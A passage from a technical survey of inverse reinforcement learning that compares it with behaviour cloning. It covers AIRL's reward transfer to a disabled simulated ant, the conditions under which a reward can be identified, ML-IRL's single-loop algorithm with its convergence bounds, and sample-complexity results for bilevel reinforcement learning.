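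GAIL's results vary even more, with a Humanoid score of 233 in the IQ-Learn paper and 3,016 in the ML-IRL paper. Differences in code and tuning can evidently matter more than differences between most of the methods, so the table is weak evidence that an accurate reward improves imitation in an unchanged environment.

### When IRL needs fewer demonstrations

IRL can have a statistical advantage over cloning even without transfer. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL in which the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. In the same environment, the methods therefore differ mainly in the set of policies they search. Cloning searches a set that the analyst specifies directly, while IRL searches the soft-optimal policies for a set of rewards.

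They measure imitation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole runs, which is zero when the two match. When each action has a fixed outcome and the expert is soft-optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, IRL's error falls in proportion to d/n. Foster and his co-authors had found the same rate for cloning when the logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of d features plus a normalising term, although their result holds up to logarithmic factors and uses a closely related measure of error.

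IRL therefore has the advantage when a simple reward produces a complicated policy, as with the driver whose reward has three weights. If each of 10,000 junctions offers three turns, a policy with separate probabilities for every junction has 20,000 free parameters for a single destination. By this count, cloning would need roughly 7,000 times as many trips as IRL. A neural network that shares information between junctions would narrow the gap.

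Cloning has the advantage when the policy is simple and no candidate reward produces it. A driver who turns left at every junction, whatever the destination, follows a rule that cloning could learn from very few trips. No weights on minutes and tolls would produce that behaviour in general, so more recordings wouldn't help IRL learn it.

Random outcomes also put IRL methods that match feature totals at a disadvantage. A driver who meets a series of red lights records more minutes, which can look partly like a preference for slow roads. The effect averages out over many trips, but it adds noise that cloning avoids by using only the driver's choice in each state. Fitting the soft-optimal policies by maximum likelihood should also avoid this noise, but that objective can have suboptimal local maxima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any IRL algorithm can be both statistically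 optimal and practical to compute when outcomes are random.

These comparisons concern how closely the learner reproduces the expert's runs. If only the reward earned matters, IRL has a guarantee that cloning lacks. When the true reward is among the candidates, the learner's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most twice the largest error in estimating the expert's average total under any candidate, plus a term for the entropy bonus. With a fixed number of features and a suitably small bonus, this bound falls as 1/√n. As with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the learner doesn't have to identify the true reward.

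The guarantee can hold even when the learner cannot reproduce the expert's runs exactly. With continuous actions, a learner will almost never choose exactly the same torque as the expert, so the kind of bound Foster and his co-authors proved may give no useful limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in such problems, a broad class of cloning methods can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. IRL avoids this by using the dynamics, provided that the true reward is among the candidates and the recordings are enough to estimate the expert's totals. The guarantee is purely theoretical and assumes that the learner can solve the control problem. It may help explain why cloning did so badly on the MuJoCo robots, whose actions are continuous, but nobody has tested that explanation on the scores above.

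## The disabled ant and the transfer of a learned reward

An accurate reward should matter more when the learner's environment differs from the expert's. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed two tests of this, one of which later researchers reused. In that test, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant runs forwards, and the learner infers a reward from its runs. The researchers then disable and shrink two of the ant's front legs and use the inferred reward to train a new policy for the damaged ant. Copying the old gait can't succeed because it no longer works with the damaged legs.

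The other test is a small maze in which a point has to reach a goal. The expert goes around the left end of a wall. At test time, the wall has moved, so the only way past it is on the right, but the goal is in the same place.

In both tests, the score is the total true reward that the new policy earns.

### A reward inside the discriminator

GAIL's discriminator ends up at 0.5 everywhere, so it is no use as a reward after training. Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial IRL (AIRL), which builds a reward into the discriminator:

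$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\beta h(s')-h(s)$$

Here π is the learner's current policy, and g and h are neural networks. The reward term is g, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping, with h as the potential.

Training alternates between two steps, as in GAIL. The first adjusts g and h so that D separates the expert's moves from the learner's. The second improves the learner's policy a little, using as the reward the log-odds of D, which equal f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s). Since −log π(a | s) averages to the policy's entropy, the learner maximises f plus an entropy bonus.

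When the two policies match, D is again 0.5 for every move. This requires exp f to equal π(a | s), so f becomes log π(a | s) instead of a constant. Kang points out that a cloned policy contains exactly the same information. AIRL improves on cloning only if it divides log π correctly between the reward and the shaping.

The three-state problem shows how this can work. On the old layout, with β = 1 and h equal to zero at the end of the trip, a fully trained discriminator satisfies

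$$g(S)+h(X)-h(S)=\log 0.881,\qquad g(S)+h(Y)-h(S)=\log 0.119$$

$$g(X)-h(X)=0,\qquad g(Y)-h(Y)=0$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h(X) − h(Y) = 2, and therefore g(X) − g(Y) = 2. This is the true difference in reward between the streets, so the learner behaves correctly after the council rebuilds the junction. g cannot represent the rival reward for turning left because the action is not one of its inputs.

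If g could also depend on the action, h = 0 and g = log π would also solve the equations. The learner could then end up with the log-policy reward, which does as badly as the clone. This is why Fu and colleagues make g depend only on the state when they want to transfer the reward.

### The original scores

The scores below are averages over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial design whose discriminator judges whole runs instead of single moves.

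| Method | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

Only AIRL with a state-only reward succeeded. In the maze, an agent trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The state-action rewards and the reused policy led the agent along the old path, which the wall now blocked. On the ant, GAIL's policy was close to optimal before the damage, but afterwards it failed to move the ant forward. The healthy ant ran sideways, but with AIRL's state-only reward the damaged ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that was not in any recording.

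The state-only restriction isn't enough, since GAN-GCL failed with it too. Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL did not learn even the original tasks well.

Restricting the reward to states may also lower performance when the robot stays the same. In a separate comparison on unmodified robots, with 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a state-action reward performed about as well as GAIL. Using a state-only reward lowered AIRL's score on Half-Cheetah from 1,840 to 892 but made little difference on Swimmer, a swimming robot. ML-IRL's score on Half-Cheetah didn't drop with the same restriction, so AIRL's drop may be due more to how it trains than to state-only rewards.

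### When the recovery is exact

Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant. Kang restates the theorem with all its conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have a fixed outcome, and training must match the expert exactly. The theorem also requires a connectivity condition, explained in the proof.

For a soft-optimal expert with a state-only reward r, log π(a | s) equals r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s), where V is the soft value function. After training, f equals the same quantity. Let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in h. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

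$$g(s)-r(s)=\Delta(s)-\beta\,\Delta(s')$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must be the same at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state. If chains of links connect all the states, Δ is a constant c, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − β)c. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the agent's decisions, as long as it cannot end the run early.

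A chessboard shows what happens without the links. Suppose every move takes a piece from a white square to a black one or back. From any square, all the squares it can reach in one move have the same colour, so no chain of links joins white to black. Now add 10 points to the reward of every white square. The piece lands on white every other move whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't change the expert's behaviour and no observer could detect it. But if the new environment allows the piece to stand still, a learner with this reward may stay on a white square forever. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay put can satisfy the condition. The piece could then reach both colours in one step from a white square, which links them.

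Random outcomes cause a different ambiguity. Suppose one action leads to X, and another leads to W or Y with equal probability. Adding 5 to the reward at W and subtracting 5 at Y leaves the average value of the gamble unchanged, so the expert behaves the same way. But the change would matter if the second action later led to W every time. Kang shows that recovering the reward now requires a stricter condition, under which only a constant Δ has the same average next-state value for every action.

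That condition may often hold. Fu and colleagues also ran AIRL on small problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and the state-only version recovered the true reward. Comparing four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 in total, while Δ has only 15 unknown differences. Randomly drawn probabilities would almost never allow a wrong answer, but an environment with a regular structure could.

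Random outcomes also make it harder for f to match log π exactly, because f depends on the state s′ where a move happens to end and log π doesn't. Kang describes a fix by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), who replace h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This removes the mismatch, except for errors in the learned model, but the stricter condition must still hold.

The state-only restriction causes its own errors if the true reward depends on actions. If the driver simply likes turning left, AIRL would attribute the 2 points to street X and predict that he mostly turns right after the rebuilding. He would still mostly turn left, as the clone predicts. Kang's remedy is to let the reward depend on the action and use the economists' anchor actions. AIRL then recovers all the other rewards if outcomes are deterministic and the anchors are right.

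Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the link condition is too weak. In their example, the middle of three states leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and each outer state leads only to itself. All three states are linked, but if chance alone decides where the agent goes, its behaviour carries no information about the reward, so their objection is correct. If the agent instead chooses among three moves with fixed outcomes, the proof above applies and the reward is recoverable.

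Their replacement condition is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This holds whenever the expert can eventually get from any state to any other, so the chessboard can satisfy it even though the bonus on white squares remains undetectable. Kang's conditions are safer to use, because the derivation of this one solves the equation for a reward error of zero and so assumes there are no errors instead of ruling them out.

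### The re-test

Zeng and colleagues repeated the ant test in 2022 with a single recorded run. They compared AIRL, IQ-Learn, f-IRL and the state-only version of ML-IRL, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood.

f-IRL comes from Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*. It matches the expert's state visits by gradient descent on the reward. Write ρ_E(s) for the share of its time that the expert spends in state s, and ρ_θ(s) for the soft-optimal policy's share under the current reward r_θ. For one common measure L of the mismatch, runs of T steps and an entropy weight of 1, the gradient is

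$$\nabla_\theta L=-\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau}\Big(\sum_t \frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)},\;\sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big)$$

The covariance is over the learner's runs τ. Reducing L raises the reward of states that tend to occur on the same runs as states where the expert spends more time than the learner. Once the learner and expert spend the same share of their time in each state, every ratio is 1, the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing. The reward doesn't become the same in every state, as GAIL's does, so it can train a new policy from scratch.

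f-IRL needs only the states that the expert visited, not the actions, and has no separate shaping network. Ni and colleagues base their claim that the reward survives a change of dynamics on AIRL's theorem, so it depends on similar conditions.

Zeng and colleagues tested two kinds of transfer. In reward transfer, the learner infers a reward in the healthy ant's environment, then uses it to train a new policy for the damaged ant. In data transfer, the learner uses the healthy ant's recordings but trains both the reward and the policy on the damaged ant.

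| Setting | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward transfer | −1.04 | 130.3 | 156.45 | 187.69 | 320.15 |
| Data transfer | −11.78 | −5.39 | 188.85 | 221.51 | 320.15 |

All three state-only rewards transferred to some extent, while IQ-Learn's reward, which depends on the old dynamics, was useless. This supports recovering a reward that is independent of the dynamics, but training on the best learned reward achieved only 59% of the return from training on the true reward.

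The ranking among the three is less certain. AIRL's score of 130.3 is identical to the one from 2017, so Zeng and colleagues probably copied it. The original experiment used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The table also gives no margins of error for the 31-point gap between f-IRL and Zeng and colleagues' own method.

Both f-IRL and ML-IRL scored more than 30 points higher in data transfer than in reward transfer. Someone who still has the recordings and a simulator of the damaged ant would apparently do better to infer the reward again than to reuse the old one. But the new reward is not necessarily what the expert wanted. The damaged ant learns to visit the states that the healthy ant visited, which is close to imitation. This works for running forwards because both ants can pass through similar states. It might work less well in the maze, where the recordings follow a path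 that is now blocked.

### AIRL's unstable training

AIRL's score of −5.39 in data transfer fits other reports that it is hard to train. Ni et al. and Zeng et al. both found that it performed poorly on unmodified robots despite extensive tuning. The recovery theorem assumes an exact match with the expert, so it does not apply to a run that fails to learn the original task.

Ni and colleagues had replaced AIRL's original policy optimiser with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more data-efficient algorithm with an entropy bonus. Zhang and Zhou also tried SAC and found that AIRL imitated the expert well. On a maze and the healthy ant, it learned faster and scored higher than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that they ran without the bonus. They had far more expert data than Ni and colleagues, with a demonstration buffer of a million entries, which may explain the difference.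 But the rewards learned with SAC transferred very badly.

Zhang and Zhou blame the entropy bonus. By their derivation, it leaves an extra term in the recovered reward, an average of the expert policy's log-probabilities, which depends on the old dynamics. To fix this, they learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC in the changed environment.

The repair may well be right, but the explanation is doubtful. The derivation assumes an expert without an entropy bonus, whereas the experts in the experiments were SAC agents. f-IRL and ML-IRL also use SAC, and their rewards transferred, so a problem specific to AIRL seems more likely. AIRL's log-odds reward already contains −log π, which acts as an entropy bonus, so training with SAC counts the bonus twice. When the learner matches the expert, the log-odds are zero everywhere, but SAC's own bonus still pushes the policy to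 be more random. Training would then keep moving the policy away from the exact match that the theorem requires.

### Rewards that only mark the path

*BC-IRL* raises a problem that can remain even when the reward depends only on the state. In its simplest experiment, an agent has to reach the centre of a square, and the learner sees four recorded trips. The maximum-entropy reward is high in narrow bands along the four paths and gives little guidance elsewhere, so an agent that starts in a new place can't tell which way the goal lies. AIRL's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an exact match in every state, and four trips cover only a few states.

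The proposed repair judges a reward by the policy it produces:

1. Improve the current policy for a few steps of PPO on the current reward.
2. Measure the squared difference between the new policy's actions and the expert's in the recorded states.
3. Work out, by differentiating through the policy update, how a change in the reward would have reduced that difference.
4. Change the reward accordingly and go back to step 1.

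The policy explores places the expert never visited. The reward there affects how the policy changes, so training shapes the reward in those places too. In the experiment with four trips, the learned reward rises gradually towards the goal. On two robot control tasks, *BC-IRL* reports more than twice the success rate of earlier IRL methods in the hardest tests of generalisation.

These tests change the task, for example by moving the start or the goal, but keep the dynamics the same. The method still accepts any state-only reward whose policy matches the expert's actions, so it doesn't remove the ambiguities of the chessboard or the gamble. A reward that rises towards the goal is also easier to learn from than one given only on arrival, even if the true reward is given only on arrival. Easier training, rather than a more accurate reward, could therefore explain part of the higher success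 rate. The method also requires a policy update that is differentiable with respect to the reward, which excludes SAC.

The maze with the moved wall is evidence against the broadest form of the claim. AIRL is a maximum-entropy method, and the expert it learned from always went around the left end of the wall. If its state-only reward had been high only along that path, the agent would have headed for the blocked side. Instead, it went around the right end and scored within half a point of an agent trained on the true reward.

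## Maximum-likelihood IRL in a single loop

ML-IRL, whose reward transferred best to the disabled ant, works much like Rust's method for inferring Harold Zurcher's costs. It searches for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Rust solved the control problem again for every candidate reward, which requires too much computation for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. Zeng and colleagues instead improve the policy once, adjust the reward once, and repeat.

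### Fitting a reward by likelihood

Let the reward r(s, a; θ) depend on parameters θ, which can be feature weights or the weights of a neural network. ML-IRL is a two-level problem. The upper level chooses θ to fit the expert's actions:

$$\max_{\theta}\;L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The lower level requires π_θ to be the soft-optimal policy for that reward:

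$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\big(r(s_t,a_t;\theta)+\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

Here 𝓗 is the entropy of the policy at one state. The upper level is the objective of behaviour cloning, except that the factor βᵗ gives later actions less weight, and the lower level makes the problem IRL.

The gradient of L has a simple form. For a soft-optimal policy, log π_θ(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). As in IQ-Learn's objective, the values of later states cancel when we add these terms along the expert's runs:

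$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\beta^{t}r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big]$$

V_θ(s₀) is the most that any policy can earn from the start, counting the entropy bonus. A small change in θ also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum. Only the change in the rewards along the learner's own runs matters, so

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\beta^{t}\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big]$$

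If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is the list of features, and the formula becomes the expert's feature totals minus the model's, as in the taxi study. In the three-state problem, suppose the only unknown is h, the reward for street X. The gradient is 0.881 minus the learner's chance of taking a. At h = 0, the learner takes a with probability 0.5, so the gradient is +0.381 and h rises. The gradient is zero at h = 2.

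The cancellation relies on averages over the next state, so it is exact only with unlimited recordings or if each action's outcome is fixed. With only a few recordings and random outcomes, following this gradient matches the expert's totals but doesn't quite maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions, so chance events such as red lights can still distort the reward.

### The cost of a nested loop

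The second term of the gradient requires runs of the soft-optimal policy for the current θ. To find that policy, a nested loop solves the soft Bellman equation after every change to θ. At a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the worst-case error a hundredfold takes about 459 sweeps, so 1,000 reward updates take about 459,000 sweeps.

Starting from the previous solution reduces the computation needed after each reward update. Suppose every soft Q-value must be correct to within 1. If an update changes no reward by more than 0.01, the solution's Q-values change by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The old values were within 1 of the old solution, so they are within 2 of the new one, and halving that error takes 69 sweeps. If the update changes no reward by more than 0.0001, the error grows to at most 1.01, and a single sweep brings it back below 1. A single loop can therefore keep the Q-values accurate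 with one sweep per update if the updates are small enough.

The smaller steps have a price. Moving a reward by 1 in total takes 100 updates of 0.01 or 10,000 updates of 0.0001:

| Method | Updates | Sweeps per update | Total sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested loop, starting from zero | 100 | 459 | 45,900 |
| Nested loop, starting from the previous solution | 100 | 69 | 6,900 |
| Single loop | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

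In this worst case, all of the saving comes from reusing the previous solution, and the single loop needs more sweeps than a nested loop that also reuses it. The single loop has the advantage if the reward steps have to be tiny anyway, for instance because each gradient comes from only a few noisy runs.

Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2022), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, propose a single-loop method for the economists' version of the problem. They argue that earlier ways of simplifying the nested loop still take too much computation when there are very many states or several continuous quantities.

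### One round of the algorithm

Each round of ML-IRL has six steps:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward. This is the value of taking each action and then continuing with the current policy, which may not be the best one.
2. Improve the policy once, by making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value.
3. Draw one recorded run of the expert.
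4. Run the new policy once in the simulator.
5. Add up βᵗ∇r along each run, and subtract the learner's total from the expert's.
6. Move θ by α times that difference, where α is the step size.

At the junction with h = 0, the expert's run goes to X with probability 0.881 and the learner's with probability 0.5. The difference is +1 if only the expert's run goes to X, −1 if only the learner's does, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.381, which equals the exact gradient. At h = 2 the average is zero, but about one round in five still gives +1 or −1, so h keeps changing by large amounts unless α is small.

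Although step 1 is written as a single line, with a finite list of states it requires solving a system of linear equations, one per state, or doing hundreds of sweeps. Steps 1 and 2 together are one round of the Newton method in Rust's inner loop. Rust needed only two such rounds per candidate, so the single loop would have saved him little computation on the bus engines.

No exact solution is available with continuous states, so Zeng and colleagues replace the first two steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), the entropy-bonus algorithm from the ant experiments. In each round, they keep the previous policy and Q networks, train them for ten runs in the simulator, collect five more runs to estimate the gradient, and update the reward network once. The version they tested is therefore a nested loop with a very short inner loop and a warm start.

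### Why the reward has to change slowly

The gradient formula requires runs of π_θ, the finished policy for the current reward. The algorithm has only a partly improved policy, which biases the gradient. Suppose h has already reached the correct value of 2 but the learner still takes action a only half the time. The estimated gradient then averages +0.381, so the algorithm raises h past the correct value. At the junction, one exact improvement would fix the policy, but in a long problem the policy can lag behind the reward for many rounds.

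Let e_k be the largest error in the soft Q-values at round k, meaning the gap between the current policy's values and those of the finished policy. Zeng and colleagues prove that

$$e_k\;\le\;\beta\,e_{k-1}+2C\,\|\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\|,\qquad C=\frac{L_r}{1-\beta}$$

where L_r is the most that the reward at any state and action can change per unit change in θ. The policy improvement shrinks the old error by a factor of β, and the change in the reward adds a new one. If θ moves by the same small amount every round, the error settles at or below 2C/(1 − β) times that amount, so slowing down the reward reduces the bias in proportion.

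In this two-timescale method, the policy changes quickly and the reward slowly. The reward is therefore almost fixed while the policy updates, which keeps the policy close to the best response. In the robot experiments, the step size was 0.003 for the policy network and 0.0001 for the reward network.

The proof's worst-case bound on the long-run average error is 4αC²/(1 − β), which is 4 million times the step size α when β = 0.99 and L_r = 1. Keeping that bound below 1 requires a step size under 0.00000025. The error on real problems is presumably far below the bound, since two million steps were enough to train the robots.

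### The convergence theorem

Suppose the algorithm runs for K rounds with a step size proportional to 1/√K. The main theorem then bounds two averages over the rounds:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi_{\theta_k}\big\|_\infty=O(K^{-1/2}),\qquad \frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2=O(K^{-1/2})$$

The first average measures how far the policy lags behind the reward, and the second how far the reward is from a point where the likelihood stops rising. The step size is a compromise because smaller steps reduce the lag but move θ less in K rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on the squared gradient, so halving the bound on the gradient itself takes sixteen times as many rounds.

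The theorem assumes that, under every policy, each state can be reached from every other, the states don't recur in a fixed cycle, and the influence of the starting state decays geometrically. The reward must change smoothly with θ and at a bounded rate. The algorithm must also compute the soft Q-function exactly.

The robot experiments don't meet these conditions. The reward networks used ReLUs, which have a sharp corner in their response, so the networks' gradients can jump. SAC only estimates the Q-function. One constant in the proof also grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. ML-IRL's good imitation scores are evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

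Even where it applies, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and this need not be the best fit. If the analyst writes the reward for X as θ² to keep it from going negative, the gradient becomes 2θ times the old one, so it is zero at θ = 0 whatever the expert did. An algorithm that starts there never changes θ and keeps predicting a 50–50 choice, although θ = √2 would fit the driver perfectly.

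### Linear rewards and maximum entropy

This cannot happen if the reward is a weighted sum of features. For any fixed policy, the expected total reward is then linear in θ. V_θ(s₀) is the maximum, over all policies, of this reward plus the policy's entropy, so it is convex in θ. L is a linear function of θ minus V_θ(s₀), so it is concave, and every stationary point is a global maximum.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that ML-IRL with linear rewards is the Lagrangian dual of maximum-entropy IRL. The multipliers that enforce the match with the expert's feature totals are therefore the reward weights that maximise the likelihood, as in the taxi study. This extends to discounted problems with an infinite horizon a similar result that Ziebart and his co-authors had proved for problems of fixed length.

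The two problems have the same optimal value apart from the sign. In the earlier example of three routes, the highest entropy that matched 1.5 motorway miles was 0.90, and the highest average log-probability of a recorded trip is −0.90. (The theorem as printed omits the minus sign.)

### A perfect fit with the wrong reward

None of these results says that the algorithm finds the expert's reward. Suppose the analyst at the junction lets the reward depend on both the turn and the street, with d for taking action a and h for reaching X. The learner's chance of taking a depends only on d + h. Every run that uses a also reaches X, so each update changes d and h by the same amount, and the difference between them stays wherever it started. The final reward therefore depends on the initial guess:

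| Starting d and h | Final d and h | Average true reward, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 (true reward) | 1.762 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 (rival reward) | 0.238 |

All three endpoints have zero gradient and the highest possible likelihood. Because the reward is linear, the stronger guarantee also holds for each. The most natural starting point, zero for both, leads to a reward under which an agent chooses at random once the council has rebuilt the junction.

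Zeng and colleagues say their algorithm "does not compromise reward estimation accuracy", although they briefly acknowledge limits to identifying rewards. The algorithm avoids the problem with GAIL, whose reward fades as training succeeds, but it singles out the true reward at the junction only because d is left out, as with AIRL. With a state-only reward, h reaches 2 from any starting point. The evidence that this helps on a harder problem comes from the disabled ant.

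Like f-IRL, the state-only version can learn from recordings without actions, because its gradient involves only the states the expert visited.

### Learning without a simulator

ML-IRL has to run its policy in the environment in every round, which its creators named as the method's main limitation. This would be unacceptable in applications such as choosing treatments for patients. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) extends the maximum-likelihood approach to offline IRL, where the learner has only recorded data and uses a generative model of the world in place of the environment.

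This adds a source of error, because a mistake in the model of the dynamics can end up in the reward. Suppose the learned model wrongly gives action a only an 80% chance of leading to X. Matching the driver's strong preference for a then requires 0.8h = 2, so the algorithm sets h, the reward for X, at 2.5 instead of 2. The two mistakes cancel in the old layout, where the model predicts the driver perfectly. If someone then gives the learner a correct map of the new layout, only the mistake in the reward remains, and the learner heads for X on 92% of trips instead of 88%.

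The consequences can be worse where the recordings barely cover the state space, because the model may be badly wrong there and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. Offline reinforcement learning commonly guards against this by penalising actions whose outcomes the model can't predict confidently.

### Wide neural networks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that the exact soft Q-function is rarely available in practice. Their follow-up, *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, shares several authors with the 2022 paper and analyses two versions of ML-IRL in which a neural network estimates this function. In the nested version, round k takes k + 2 steps of soft Q-learning, so the inner loop gets longer as training goes on. The single-loop version takes one step per round.

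After K rounds, the bound on the squared gradient falls as K^(−1/4) for the nested version and K^(−1/8) for the single loop, apart from an error that depends on network size. These bounds don't show the significant saving that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the single loop. K rounds of the nested version take about K²/2 Q-learning steps, so its bound also falls as the −1/8 power of the number of those steps. To reach the same accuracy, the single loop would need as many Q-learning steps and far more reward updates and sampled runs.

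The other result is that when a network has a very large number m of hidden units, a stationary point is close to a global maximum of the likelihood. Such a network can learn while each weight stays close to its random starting value, so its output is almost linear in the weights, like a weighted sum of many fixed random features. The likelihood is then concave, as in the linear case, up to an error proportional to 1/√m.

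The theory covers two-layer networks and a finite set of actions, but the experiments used continuous torques and networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. As in 2022, they trained with SAC for ten runs per reward update, so they didn't test the algorithm that takes a single step per round.

Zhang and colleagues then say they have shown how to recover the true reward. Their result assumes that the analyst knows the true reward of one action in one state, and it bounds how far the learned reward's likelihood falls below the true reward's. At the junction, the rival reward has exactly the same likelihood as the true reward. Knowing one of the four rewards there would still leave three unknowns and one equation. Concavity doesn't help identify the true reward, because a concave function can have a flat top, as L does along the line d + h = 2.

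Their bound on the number of recordings also looks wrong. It falls with the square of the network's width, so a wide enough network would need only one recording for any accuracy. But one trip through the junction isn't enough to tell whether the driver takes action a on 88% of trips or on all of them.

### Newer bounds for two-level problems

IRL is one of several problems in which an upper level sets a reward and a lower level optimises a policy for it. Another is training a language model on human preferences, where the upper level fits a model of what people like. These problems are generally harder than ML-IRL because the upper level's gradient depends on how the best policy shifts when the reward changes, and computing that shift directly involves a large matrix of second derivatives. ML-IRL avoids the matrix because the values cancel along the expert's runs.

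*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026; a different Zeng) avoids it for general problems by training two policies at once. One maximises the lower-level reward plus an entropy bonus. The other also takes the upper level's objective into account, and comparing the two supplies the missing part of the gradient. The algorithm runs in a single loop, with the value estimates changing fastest, the policies more slowly and the reward slowest. With a fixed entropy bonus, the reward's step size has shrunk by a factor of 10,000 after a million rounds, and the policies' by a factor of 1,000.

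With a fixed entropy bonus, the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient below ε grows as ε⁻³, ignoring logarithmic factors. To solve the problem without the bonus, the algorithm has to phase it out gradually, which raises the growth to ε⁻¹⁰. The ε⁻³ rate is the relevant one for a soft-optimal expert, because the model of such an expert includes the bonus. In both cases, the algorithm is guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point.

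The theorem assumes that a certain matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters is invertible, which is never true for the paper's policies. They have one parameter per state and action, and adding the same number to all the parameters in a state does not change the policy. Fixing one parameter in each state would remove this obstacle, though the matrix might still fail to be invertible for other reasons.

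*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) reduces the number of samples to order ε⁻². Its method uses the soft-optimal policy's proportionality to exp Q to get a direct formula for how that policy changes with the reward. An error remains if the policy network can't represent the soft-optimal policy exactly. The method is a nested loop with several policy updates for each reward update.

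| Method | Structure | What the bound counts | Growth as ε shrinks | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Single loop | Rounds, with exact Q-values | ε⁻² | 4 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nested loop | Q-learning steps | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single loop | Q-learning steps | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times |
| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, fixed bonus | Single loop | Samples | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
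| Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, no bonus | Single loop | Samples | ε⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Saxena and colleagues | Nested loop | Samples | ε⁻² | 4 times |

The rows count different things under different assumptions, so they don't rank the algorithms, but they do show that single loops have no general theoretical advantage. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues concede that nested loops may be close to optimal in theory with well-chosen step sizes and inner-loop lengths, but they object that nobody knows in advance how to choose them. A nested method needs a target accuracy before it starts, because the target determines how long each inner loop runs, and training past the planned end doesn't improve the guarantee. Their single loop needs no target, and its bound keeps falling for as long as it runs.

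## Nine methods compared on running time and reward accuracy

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight existing methods and its own new one on running time and on how closely each learned reward matches the true reward. The timings show which method is fastest in practice, which convergence bounds don't.

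The comparison used six simulated tasks: moving a point through a small, a medium and a large maze, doing four chores in a kitchen with a robot arm, turning a pen with a robot hand, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. On each task, every method learned from the same number of demonstrations, which ranged from 19 in the kitchen to 2,000 in each maze. The results are averages over five runs.

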